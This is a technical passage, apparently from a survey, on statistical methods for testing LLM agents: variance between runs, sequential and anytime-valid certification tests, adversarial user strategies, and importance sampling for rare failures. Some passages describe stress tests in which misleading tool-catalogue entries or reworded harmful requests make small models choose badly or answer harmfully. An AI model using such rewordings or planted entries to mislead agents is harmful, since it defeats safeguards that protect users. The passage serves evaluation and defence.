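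Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made many comparisons between language models and found that at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, variation between runs was usually larger than the variation that remained between tasks after pairing. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, averaging results over five successive training checkpoints raised the difference between two models from 1.7 to 3.5 times its standard error, which turned an inconclusive result into a clear one. On another coding benchmark at temperature 0.2, variation between tasks was larger, so repeated runs would have helped less.

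Even paired comparisons leave many rankings unsettled. Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their 16-model leaderboard. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, re-analysed another public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

*Power analysis* estimates how large a test must be to detect a real difference of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs per task for each agent as

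n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²,

where Δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation of the suite's score from run to run. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 1.5 points, a 2-point difference needs about 9 runs per task and a 1-point difference about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the runs. On 500 tasks, that is 9,000 runs for the two agents together, or 36,000. The figure for a 1-point difference ranges from 8 to 51 runs across the standard deviations they observed.

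These estimates apply only to the 500 tasks in the suite, because σ doesn't include ω². Suppose the shop runs both versions nine times on each of 500 refund tasks. With the example's variances, the smallest difference it could reliably detect on those tasks is about 2 points. For all requests, the smallest difference is 2.8 points at a correlation of 0.9 and 4.8 points at a correlation of 0.5. Even unlimited runs on the same tasks would only reduce the 2.8 points to 1.9.

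Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. A developer who tries each configuration once and keeps the highest scorer may well be choosing one that had a lucky run.

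### Matching the allocation to the aim

To certify an average over all requests, a tester does best to use new tasks and run each one once, unless tasks are expensive. The tester doesn't need to separate the variance between tasks from the variance between runs, because with one run on each of M tasks and an average success rate μ, the total variance of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/M, the ordinary binomial formula.

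Certifying the score on a fixed suite requires some repeated runs, because one run per task can't show how much the results vary between runs. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on 100 tasks, the standard error could be anywhere from 0 to 4.9 points, depending on how much each task's outcome varies between runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose running every task once and a random subset twice, then using the number of tasks whose two runs disagree to set the width of the confidence interval. They tested this on records of 880 programming tasks with five runs each, using 880 first runs and 220 second runs. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs picked at random from the full record, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

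**Ranking two agents** calls for testing both on the same tasks, usually with more runs per task than certifying one of them. The cost formula still applies, with ω² in place of τ². If a new task costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of runs per task rises from 5 for one refund agent to about 11 for each of two similar versions.

**Finding unstable tasks** requires repeated runs, however many tasks the tester has. A sensible plan is to run every task a few times, then use most of the remaining runs on those with mixed results. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, use a similar plan to estimate the average on a fixed suite more precisely. After a short pilot, they allocate the remaining runs roughly in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's success probability, so a task with p = 0.5 gets about 1.7 times as many as one with p = 0.9.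 They estimate p(1 − p) from the pilot, using results from the whole suite so that they don't assume a task with no failures yet will never fail.

Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the variance of the average by 12.8% at a budget of 8 runs per task and by 33.6% at 64, compared with running every task the same number of times. A tester who knew every p in advance could have reduced it by about 60%.

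This allocation is less suitable for finding occasional failures. A request that the agent handles correctly 95% of the time will usually pass every run of a short pilot, and would then get relatively few of the remaining runs. If a shop already knows which requests are unreliable and wants to find hidden failures among the rest, it should use its extra runs on the requests that have passed every time so far.

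## Statistical model checking: turning sampled runs into a verdict

A shop deciding whether to release a refund agent needs a yes or a no, which *statistical model checking* derives from the observed success rate. The tester states a property that every run either has or lacks, samples runs at random, checks each one, and uses the count to decide whether the probability of the property is above a threshold. The decision can be wrong, but the tester sets in advance how often. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) separates this question from the harder one of estimating the probability itself. Showing that an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time can take far fewer runs than measuring its success rate to within one percentage point.

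### Writing a property that a program can check

Suppose the shop wants to certify that the agent issues no refund before it has verified the customer's identity. A program that reads trajectories needs a more exact version:

> Whenever a refund takes effect, an earlier step in the same run matched the customer's details to the account that owns the order.

Under this wording, looking up someone else's account doesn't count as verification. A refund call that the surrounding program blocks isn't a violation, because no money moves.

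Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, include a similar rule among the safety properties of an agent that does compliance work for a financial firm. They count a run as compliant only if every step obeys every rule, so a trajectory of any length gives a single yes-or-no result, and probability applies only across runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents, suggests requiring, for example, that the probability of accessing data without authentication be below 0.01. Only one of the studies it covers treats safety as a probability.

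The tester must be able to decide the property from a finite run. An unfinished run can't show that "the agent eventually refunds the customer" is false, so that property needs a deadline, such as 30 steps.

An agent could pass a test of the identity rule by never refunding anyone. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which tests control software that a vendor delivers as a sealed program, avoids this problem by counting an episode as a failure if it misses its goal or breaks a safety constraint. The shop could likewise require both a correct final database and no refund before the identity check. The identity rule would still need its own, stricter test, because breaking it is far worse than a needless refusal.

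Sometimes a check can't be completed, for instance because part of the log is missing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) records such cases as unevaluated and leaves them out of the count. This is harmless if logs go missing at random. But if the agent tends to crash just after a bad refund, leaving those runs out hides the violations, so a cautious tester would count them as failures.

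### Sampling instead of modelling the agent

Ordinary probabilistic model checking calculates a probability from a complete description of a system's states and the chance of moving from each to the next. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and nobody can write such a description for a language model that reads free text. In the early 2000s, Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons, and separately Thomas Hérault and colleagues, proposed simulating the system instead. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) cites their papers as the original work on the method. Engineers have since used it on hardware, biological models and computer security.

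As Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, explain, the method requires only that someone can execute the system. Each run is a draw from whatever distribution the system defines, and the tester never needs to know that distribution. The number of runs depends on the threshold and the permitted error rates, not on the size of the system, so a test of the refund agent takes no more runs if its model has a trillion parameters instead of a billion. (Some tools do learn an explicit model from recorded runs and then check that model.)

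But each run takes far longer than in the older applications. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) took a well-known simulation of segregation, in which residents move if too few neighbours resemble them, and let a language model make part of the decision for one resident. The overall behaviour of the simulation didn't change, but it ran far more slowly. The number of runs a test needs therefore matters much more when a language model is involved.

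### Tests with a fixed number of runs

The simplest rule for choosing a sample size is *Hoeffding's bound*. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of error of at most α, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

independent runs. At 95% confidence, an estimate within 5 percentage points takes 738 runs, and one within 1 point takes 18,445. The precision is squared in the formula, so an estimate five times as precise takes 25 times as many runs.

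Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true success rate is, but its margin of error doesn't depend on the results of the runs. If all 738 runs succeed, Hoeffding's interval for the success rate is 95% to 100%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 99.5% to 100%. Budde and colleagues call the widespread use of Hoeffding's bound inefficient and recommend Clopper–Pearson. Even in its worst case, a success rate of 50%, Clopper–Pearson needs only about 400 runs to estimate the rate within 5 percentage points.

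For a rule that the agent should almost never break, the tester only needs an upper limit on the violation rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. A tester who sees no violation in 299 runs can therefore state, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a violation. The limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a million would take about three million runs, and testers need other methods for failures that rare.

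When violations do occur, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer violations in n runs would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summed over j from 0 to k.

With k = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = α, the zero-violation rule. One violation in 299 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The table gives the number of runs needed for a given limit at 95% confidence.

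| Violations seen | Runs for a limit of 5% | Runs for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. The zero-violation test needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents. An agent that breaks the identity rule in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the 1% limit, passes the 299-run test only 74% of the time. It passes the 473-run test, which allows one violation, 92% of the time.

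A shop usually has several rules, and it can check all of them on the same runs. But if it tests 20 rules at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be far more than 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the rules, so each gets 0.25%. With a limit of 1%, checking all 20 rules then takes 597 clean runs, about twice the 299 needed for one.

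### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

A test with a fixed number of runs can waste some of them. If the refund agent fails its first ten requests, the tester already has good reason to reject it. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, which can stop early. After each run, the tester compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, and stops as soon as one explains them sufficiently better than the other.

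Suppose the shop wants to accept an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and reject one that succeeds 90% of the time, with an error rate of 5% in each case. After s successes and f failures, the tester computes

Λ = s × ln(0.95/0.90) − f × ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.054s − 0.693f.

Λ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of these results for an agent that succeeds on 95% of runs and their probability for one that succeeds on 90%. The agent passes if Λ reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and fails if Λ falls to −2.94. Otherwise, the tester runs the agent again.

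Both agents usually succeed, so each success is weak evidence, and the earliest possible pass comes after 55 successes in a row. A failure is twice as likely from the worse agent and cancels about 13 successes. One failure delays the earliest possible pass to run 69, and two delay it to run 83. Five failures at the start are enough to reject the agent.

The next table uses Wald's approximations to show how the test behaves for agents of different quality. These approximations are slightly low because they ignore how far Λ overshoots the limit at the last step.

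| True success rate | Chance of passing | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 100% | 65 |
| 95% | 95% | 160 |
| 92.8% | 50% | 230 |
| 90% | 5% | 130 |
| 80% | almost 0 | 30 |

A fixed-size test with about the same error rates takes roughly 290 runs and passes the agent if at least about 93% of them succeed. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the sequential test needs around 45% fewer runs on average, and the saving is larger for agents that are clearly good or clearly bad. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when the agent's true success rate is one of the two the tester chose. The number of runs varies from test to test, so the tester still needs to budget for more than the average.

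Wald's limits are approximate, but the two actual error rates never add up to more than the two intended ones. Legay and Delahaye report an example from Younes's thesis with intended error rates of 20% and 10%. In 10,000 simulated tests, the actual rates were no more than 17.5% and 8.2%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report larger reductions in the number of runs. They say that the sequential test needs about 58 runs where Hoeffding's bound needs 184, and about 300 where the bound needs 18,445. But the bound's figures are for estimating a rate to within 10 points or 1 point, while the sequential test only chooses between two rates. In the 58-run example, the rates are 85% and 95%, and a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 90 to choose between them. The figure of 300 can't be for rates one point apart near 95%, because by the paper's own formula it takes about 3,200 runs to tell a 95%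 agent from a 94% agent. It takes about 300 runs to show that an agent that never fails has a success rate above 99%.

### Agents that fall between the thresholds

A test needs a gap between the success rate it should accept and the rate it should reject. Suppose the shop used 90% for both. An agent at 89.99% and one at 90.01% produce almost identical results, so any test of practical length passes them about equally often. If the test wrongly passed the first only 5% of the time, it would wrongly reject the second about 95% of the time. Legay and Delahaye call the gap an *indifference region* because the tester is content with either verdict for an agent inside it. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) proves error limits for a sequential test of language models only for success rates outside such a gap.

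A certificate based on the shop's test should therefore say "more than 90%", not "95%". The test limits the chance of passing an agent with a success rate of 90% or below to 5%, but an agent at 92.8% passes half the time. To certify 95%, the shop must make 95% the rate it rejects. If it accepts 99%, the shortest possible pass is 72 successes in a row, each failure cancels about 39 successes, and a 99% agent needs about 107 runs on average.

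Another way to handle borderline agents is to add a third verdict. AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's software for testing agents, computes a confidence interval for the success rate and compares it with a threshold θ. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above θ and fails if the whole interval is below θ. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With θ = 0.85, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200. The third verdict is useful because it distinguishes too little evidence from evidence that the agent is bad.

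The verdict can depend on the type of interval. AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval, whose lower end for 180 successes in 200 runs is 0.851. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.8498, just under 0.85, which would make the same result inconclusive. Budde and colleagues class the Wilson interval as unsound because, for some true rates, it misses the true rate more often than its confidence level allows. The excess is tiny here. An agent with a true rate of 0.85 gets 180 or more successes in 2.55% of tests, compared with the 2.5% that a 95% interval should allow at that end.

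The problem is worse when the threshold is near 100%. With θ = 0.999, one failure in 100 runs puts the entire Wilson interval below the threshold, so the agent fails the test. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 0.999 has at least one failure in 9.5% of such tests. For one failure in 100 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval correctly gives an inconclusive verdict.

### Why a tester can't stop when the result looks good

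The error rate of a fixed test holds only if the results are checked once, after a number of runs chosen in advance. After an inconclusive result, the tester may want to run the agent more and check again, and AgentAssay reports how many more runs are needed. Each further check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck.

The table of fixed tests shows how fast this adds up. Suppose an agent fails in exactly 5% of runs, so it should not get a certificate for "less than 5%". A tester checks the results after 59 runs and issues the certificate if there were no failures. Otherwise, the tester continues to 93 runs and allows one failure in total, then to 124 and allows two, then to 153 and allows three. Each of these tests is valid alone, with an error rate just under 5%. But the chance that the agent has passed by the end of each stage is 4.8%, 7.5%, 9.3% and 10.6%. A tester who kept adding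 stages could eventually certify almost any agent with a 5% failure rate.

Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough is also invalid, even if the tester doesn't care which way the result goes. Budde and colleagues explain that the interval's width depends on the observed rate, so the stopping point does too. They describe a valid two-stage alternative. The tester allocates part of the permitted error to a pilot that gives a rough range for the rate, then calculates how many runs the worst case in that range needs. Wald's test is valid as long as the tester continues until Λ reaches one of the limits, because the calculation accounts for that stopping rule.

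Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that stays valid even if the tester checks it after every run and stops at any time. To show that an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, the tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by about 1.056 after each success, and halves it after each failure. The agent passes if the score ever reaches 20, which takes 56 runs if none fail and more otherwise.

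For an agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because each run multiplies it on average by 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is 1. In 1939 Jean Ville published a theorem that a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the score.

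These multipliers are best for detecting an agent that succeeds 95% of the time. Other values are valid but may be slower. In the researchers' simulations, false certificates stayed at or below 4.71% for every setting, but the average number of runs before a certificate ranged from 14.6 to 403.9. Once the score reaches 20, the certificate stands whatever happens later, and the researchers checked that their software kept it through 340 failures in a row. The certificate shows that the agent's success rate was above 90% at some point during the test, so a shop needs separate monitoring to know that it still is.

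The test requires a bad agent's chance of success to be at or below the threshold on every run, given the results so far, but the runs don't have to be fully independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example that breaks this requirement, in which a single coin toss decides whether all runs succeed or all fail. Each run on its own has a 50% chance of success, yet a test for "better than 50%" passes the agent half the time. Something similar could happen to the refund agent if a tester did every run on a day when the order database was fast.

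A Bayesian tester instead starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is, and updates it with each result. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents a stopping method for tests of language models, points out that the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. For example, if every success rate is equally plausible at first, 58 successes in a row give a 95% probability that the rate is above 95%, whether or not the tester planned to stop there.

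This is correct, but it doesn't limit how often bad agents get certificates. The more often the tester looks, the more likely an agent at exactly 95% is to reach such a result. A company testing its own agent may be happy with the Bayesian answer. An auditor who must rely on a vendor's test has more reason to want a limit on false certificates, because the vendor chooses both the prior and the stopping point.

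### What AgentAssay's savings show

Bhardwaj reports that AgentAssay cuts the cost of testing agents by 78% to 100% while keeping the same statistical guarantees. The evidence comes from simple e-commerce, customer support and coding tasks, on which four models succeeded every time. A run usually involved little more than 100 tokens.

The 78% saving comes from Wald's test, which stopped after 22 runs where a fixed test used 100. No run failed, so Λ reached the limit at run 22 every time. This is the best case for a sequential test. A shop whose agent sometimes fails should expect a saving closer to the 45% in the refund example, and less if the agent is borderline. A worked example in the paper also overstates the saving, giving an average of 34 runs to detect that an agent has dropped from 90% to 80%, when the paper's formula gives about 54.

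AgentAssay can also summarise each run as a *fingerprint*, a list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its output was. It then tests whether two versions' fingerprints differ. According to the paper, this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while tests of the success rate detected none. But Bhardwaj hadn't yet tested agents with deliberately introduced faults, so there was no known change to detect, and some or all of the 86% could be false alarms. Even a real difference in fingerprints may be harmless, since agents often reach the same result by different routes.

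The 100% saving comes from reusing recorded runs, which works well for some purposes. If the shop writes a new rule about identity checks, it can apply the rule to last month's transcripts of real customer conversations without running the agent. It can't add more runs, so it has to accept whatever confidence the existing number supports. Recordings of the old version also contain no evidence about a new one, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a decline requires new runs.

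Another proposal is to give a new version a head start based on earlier results. According to the paper, the effect on error rates remains small if the head start comes from no more than 20 earlier runs. But with the settings in the paper's example, 20 earlier successes put Λ past the limit for a pass, so the new version would be certified without a single run.

### Certifying how agents choose tools

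*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies the fixed-sample method to agents that choose from a catalogue of about 300 tools, to which outsiders can add entries. A search step picks ten tools, and a language model chooses one of them. Each trial has ten rounds and succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each kind of misleading entry and calculated a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound.

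They report an upper bound on success because they want to show that agents are unreliable. For two kinds of misleading entry, the bound was about 20%, which corresponds to around 180 successes in 1,000 trials. Using the trial as the unit is sound, because trials are independent even though the rounds within a trial are not.

An agent that chose well 85% of the time would complete all ten rounds in only 20% of trials, if the rounds were independent and equally hard. In each round, a language model wrote new misleading entries in response to the agent's last choice. These entries weren't typical of any real catalogue, and they concentrated the test on cases likely to cause errors. The bound therefore applies to that stress test and doesn't measure how often the agents would choose badly in ordinary use. The models tested were all small and open-weight, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

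### When the difference is too small to settle

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, ask how many runs it takes to certify the best way for an agent to recover from a failure. The options include trying again, checking the current result, and handing the task to another agent. Their rule applies Hoeffding's bound to all the options at once. With three options, n runs of each and a 5% chance of error, it certifies one as the best only if its observed success rate leads the others by more than

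2 × √(ln(120) / 2n).

To be certified, an option must have an observed lead of about 27 points at 128 runs per option, or 14 points at 512. In simulations with known success rates, when the best option was 40 points ahead, the rule certified it in 40.5% of cases with 64 runs per option and 97.9% with 128. When the best option was 6 points ahead, the rule certified it in fewer than 0.1% of cases, even with 512 runs. The rule never certified a wrong option in these simulations. In a pilot with real agents and 32 runs per option, it left all 12 situations unresolved after correction for multiple tests.

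Xu and colleagues conclude that detecting differences of 5 to 10 points, which they consider typical, would take hundreds or thousands of runs per option. This is partly because they use Hoeffding's bound, with which it would take about 2,660 runs per option just to bring the required lead down to 6 points. An ordinary comparison of two success rates has an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference with about 1,100 runs per option if both rates are near 50%, or about 400 if both are near 90%. Even that is more runs than most testers can do for every decision.

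If two options are exactly equally good, no number of runs can reliably certify that they are. Xu and colleagues prove that any rule with an error rate of at most 5% certifies such a tie at most 5% of the time, because a tiny difference would produce almost the same data. A shop can avoid the problem by asking whether one option is at most 5 points worse than the other, which a finite number of runs can settle.

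### When users choose the inputs

All these tests assume that chance determines everything that varies between runs. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking can't handle systems that also contain choices with no probabilities attached (*nondeterminism*). A customer's choice of what to write is one example. The tester can draw requests from past records, but a fraudster doesn't choose a message at random.

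Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but in 20% of conversations where the customer claims to be writing for a sick relative. If 0.5% of customers in the test make that claim, the overall violation rate is about 0.2%, and the agent will probably earn a certificate for "less than 1%". The certificate is correct for that mix of customers, but a fraudster who always makes the claim will avoid the identity check 20% of the time.

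Researchers in model checking handle such choices with a *scheduler*, a rule that settles every open choice and leaves only chance. For the refund agent, a scheduler would be a complete strategy for the customer, including how to react to each reply. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) describes the basic method of picking many schedulers at random and running a separate statistical test with each, to find the one that makes the property most or least likely. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that picking at random may be inefficient, and improves the search by concentrating the runs on the most promising schedulers.

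*Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) derives the confidence bounds needed for testing many schedulers (strategies for choosing actions), because the worst result among many is partly bad luck. If the agent breaks the rule in 5% of runs under each of 50 strategies, and the tester tries each strategy 20 times, there is a 98% chance that at least one will show a violation rate of 15% or more. The tester should therefore retest the apparent worst strategy with new runs.

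A shop can certify its agent against a fixed list of strategies. For 50 strategies and a limit of 1% on each, the Bonferroni correction requires 688 clean runs per strategy, or 34,400 in total, compared with 299 for a single mix of customers. The certificate holds however a customer chooses among the 50 strategies, but it doesn't cover any others. No list can be complete, because people can phrase a request in endless ways, and a search that finds no successful attack doesn't rule out one that a cleverer attacker could find.

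## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Suppose the refund agent sends money to a stranger in one run out of 10,000. In a shop with 10,000 requests a day, this would happen about once a day, yet a test of 1,000 runs would miss it 90% of the time. If a tester counts failures in n independent runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of failures).

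Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or a million runs here. At ten cents a run, that would cost $100,000. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs needed at about 10¹¹.

After only about 30,000 runs with no failures, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate at or below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but it doesn't estimate how far below that the rate is.

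### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A failure rate of one in 10,000 can arise in two ways. The agent might fail once in 10,000 runs on every request, or it might fail every time on one request in 10,000 and never on the rest. Testers can find the first kind of failure by repeating a request, but they have to try new requests to find the second.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the rare outputs of five small models trained to refuse harmful requests. For each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

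| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes. In any search for rare failures, the grader's error rate has to be well below the failure rate the tester wants to measure. Comparing databases, which is how the refund agent is graded, is much less prone to such errors than relying on a language model's judgment.

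A failure that is very rare for one wording of a request can be common for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer attempts. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of customers write in their own words.

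### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a rare failure occurs by testing an altered version of the agent that fails more often. To correct for the alteration, the tester weights each failure by how likely the real agent was to produce that run, relative to the altered version.

Let p(y) be the probability that the real agent produces run y, and q(y) the probability that the altered version does. Let h(y) be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 if not. The failure probability μ is a sum over all possible runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) doesn't change it:

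μ = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y).

The last expression is the average of [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y) over runs of the altered version. The tester can therefore estimate μ from n such runs as

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

Each term has an expected value of μ, so the estimate is unbiased, provided the altered version can produce every failure the real agent can.

For example, suppose the real agent refunds the wrong card in 0.01% of runs and the altered version does so in 20%, with each such run 2,000 times as likely as in the real agent. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000. In 1,000 runs of the altered version, the tester sees about 200 failures. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 0.01%. The typical error is about 6% of that rate. Direct sampling would take 2.5 million runs to be as accurate.

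The method becomes unreliable when the alteration increases some failures much more than others. Suppose half of the wrong refunds happen because the customer asks for the wrong card, and half because the agent opens the wrong account, so each has a probability of 0.005%. The altered version gives in to the customer in 20% of runs, but it opens the wrong account in only 0.001%, less often than the real agent. A failure of the second type has a weight of 5, and 99% of 1,000-run tests will contain none. Those tests give estimates of about 0.005%, half the true figure. The remaining 1% give about 0.5%, 50 times too high. The estimates are still correct on average, but almost none of them is close to the true figure.

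Yang and colleagues express this as a formula for the variance of the estimate:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of altered runs that fail. The quantity χ² measures how far the mix of failures in the altered version differs from the mix in the real agent. It is zero when every failure becomes more likely by the same factor. Raising r helps only if χ² stays small.

The tester can't reliably detect a large χ² from the results. In the example, most tests miss the failures with large weights and contain about 200 failures with identical weights, which looks ideal. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostic, which measures how evenly the observed weights are spread, can look good even when the true variance is arbitrarily large.

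Mixing in ordinary runs limits how large the weights can get. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when it concentrates a test on the inputs most likely to cause errors. If half of all runs come from the real agent, q(y) is at least half of p(y), so no weight can exceed 2. But the wrong-account failure would still appear in only 3% of 1,000-run tests. If the altered version might never produce some type of failure, only the 500 ordinary runs can show that this type is rare, and 500 clean runs support an upper limit of about 0.6% on its probability. Importance sampling can give a good estimate of a very small probability, but a certificate based on it also depends on the assumption that the altered version covers every important type of failure.

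### How well importance sampling works on language models

Angell and colleagues changed each model internally so that it gave harmful answers more often. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the change, because too weak a change produces few failures and too strong a change produces answers the real model would hardly ever give. Most estimates from 1,000 altered answers per request agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary ones. They report matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for probabilities around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples where these were rare.

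The agreement between the estimates and direct sampling is convincing for probabilities around 1% but much less so near one in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one harmful answer on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no direct test could confirm.

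Yang and colleagues studied even rarer failures by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate. In their main test, the model "failed" if a particular token appeared anywhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. Every ordinary run helps the tester calculate the true probability, even if the token never appears, because the tester can read the model's probability for that token at every step. For the altered version, they trained a copy of the model to favour the chosen token and penalised it for departing too far from the original.

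For tokens with a probability between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method used around 950 times less computing. The benefit was smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens all had to appear, in any order, the largest reduction was 11-fold. For the most common such event, with a probability of 0.66%, training made the method use about 150 times as much computing as direct sampling.

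These results show that a language model's very rare outputs can sometimes be measured. But the models were small (the larger had about 2.6 billion parameters), and a factor of ten is a loose standard for a certificate. Training the copy also requires a signal that shows which changes make the failure more likely. Such a signal is easy to get for a single token, but for "the agent sends money to a stranger" the tester would have to find a substitute, such as the probability of opening an account that doesn't match the customer's name. Yang and colleagues suggest using a condition that the failure requires. If the substitute misses some of the ways the failure can happen, the estimate will usually be too low.

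### Why long agent runs are harder

A run's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens, which can easily number in the thousands, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the real and altered probabilities is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, independently for each token. The uneven weights then multiply the number of runs needed by roughly e^(0.01 × L), where L is the number of tokens. This factor is about 1.6 for 50 tokens, 150 for 500, and 5 × 10²¹ for 5,000.

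A tester can avoid most of this by altering only part of the run. Angell and colleagues let the altered model write the beginning of an answer and the real model write the rest, so every later token has a weight of exactly 1. A tester could alter only the step where the refund agent chooses a payment method. This limits how much the weights vary, but it makes failures more common only if they begin at that step.

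Tool responses are less of a problem than they seem. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and those of the tools' responses. If the tools treat the real and altered agents alike, their terms cancel:

w(run) = Π p(actionₜ | history) / q(actionₜ | history).

Angell and colleagues propose this formula for conversations, with a simulated user in place of the tools, but they didn't test it. The formula fails if the altered agent changes how the tools behave, for example by issuing so many refunds that a fraud system locks the shop's account. Altering the model doesn't make rare tool faults more common. If a wrong refund requires the database to return a stale record, which happens once in 10,000 lookups, the tester also has to make stale records more frequent and include that change in the weight.

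Calculating the weights requires token probabilities from both versions, and building the altered version usually requires access to the model's internals. An outside auditor of a closed model has neither, so the developer would have to run the test or give the auditor special access. The altered agent also needs a sandbox. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

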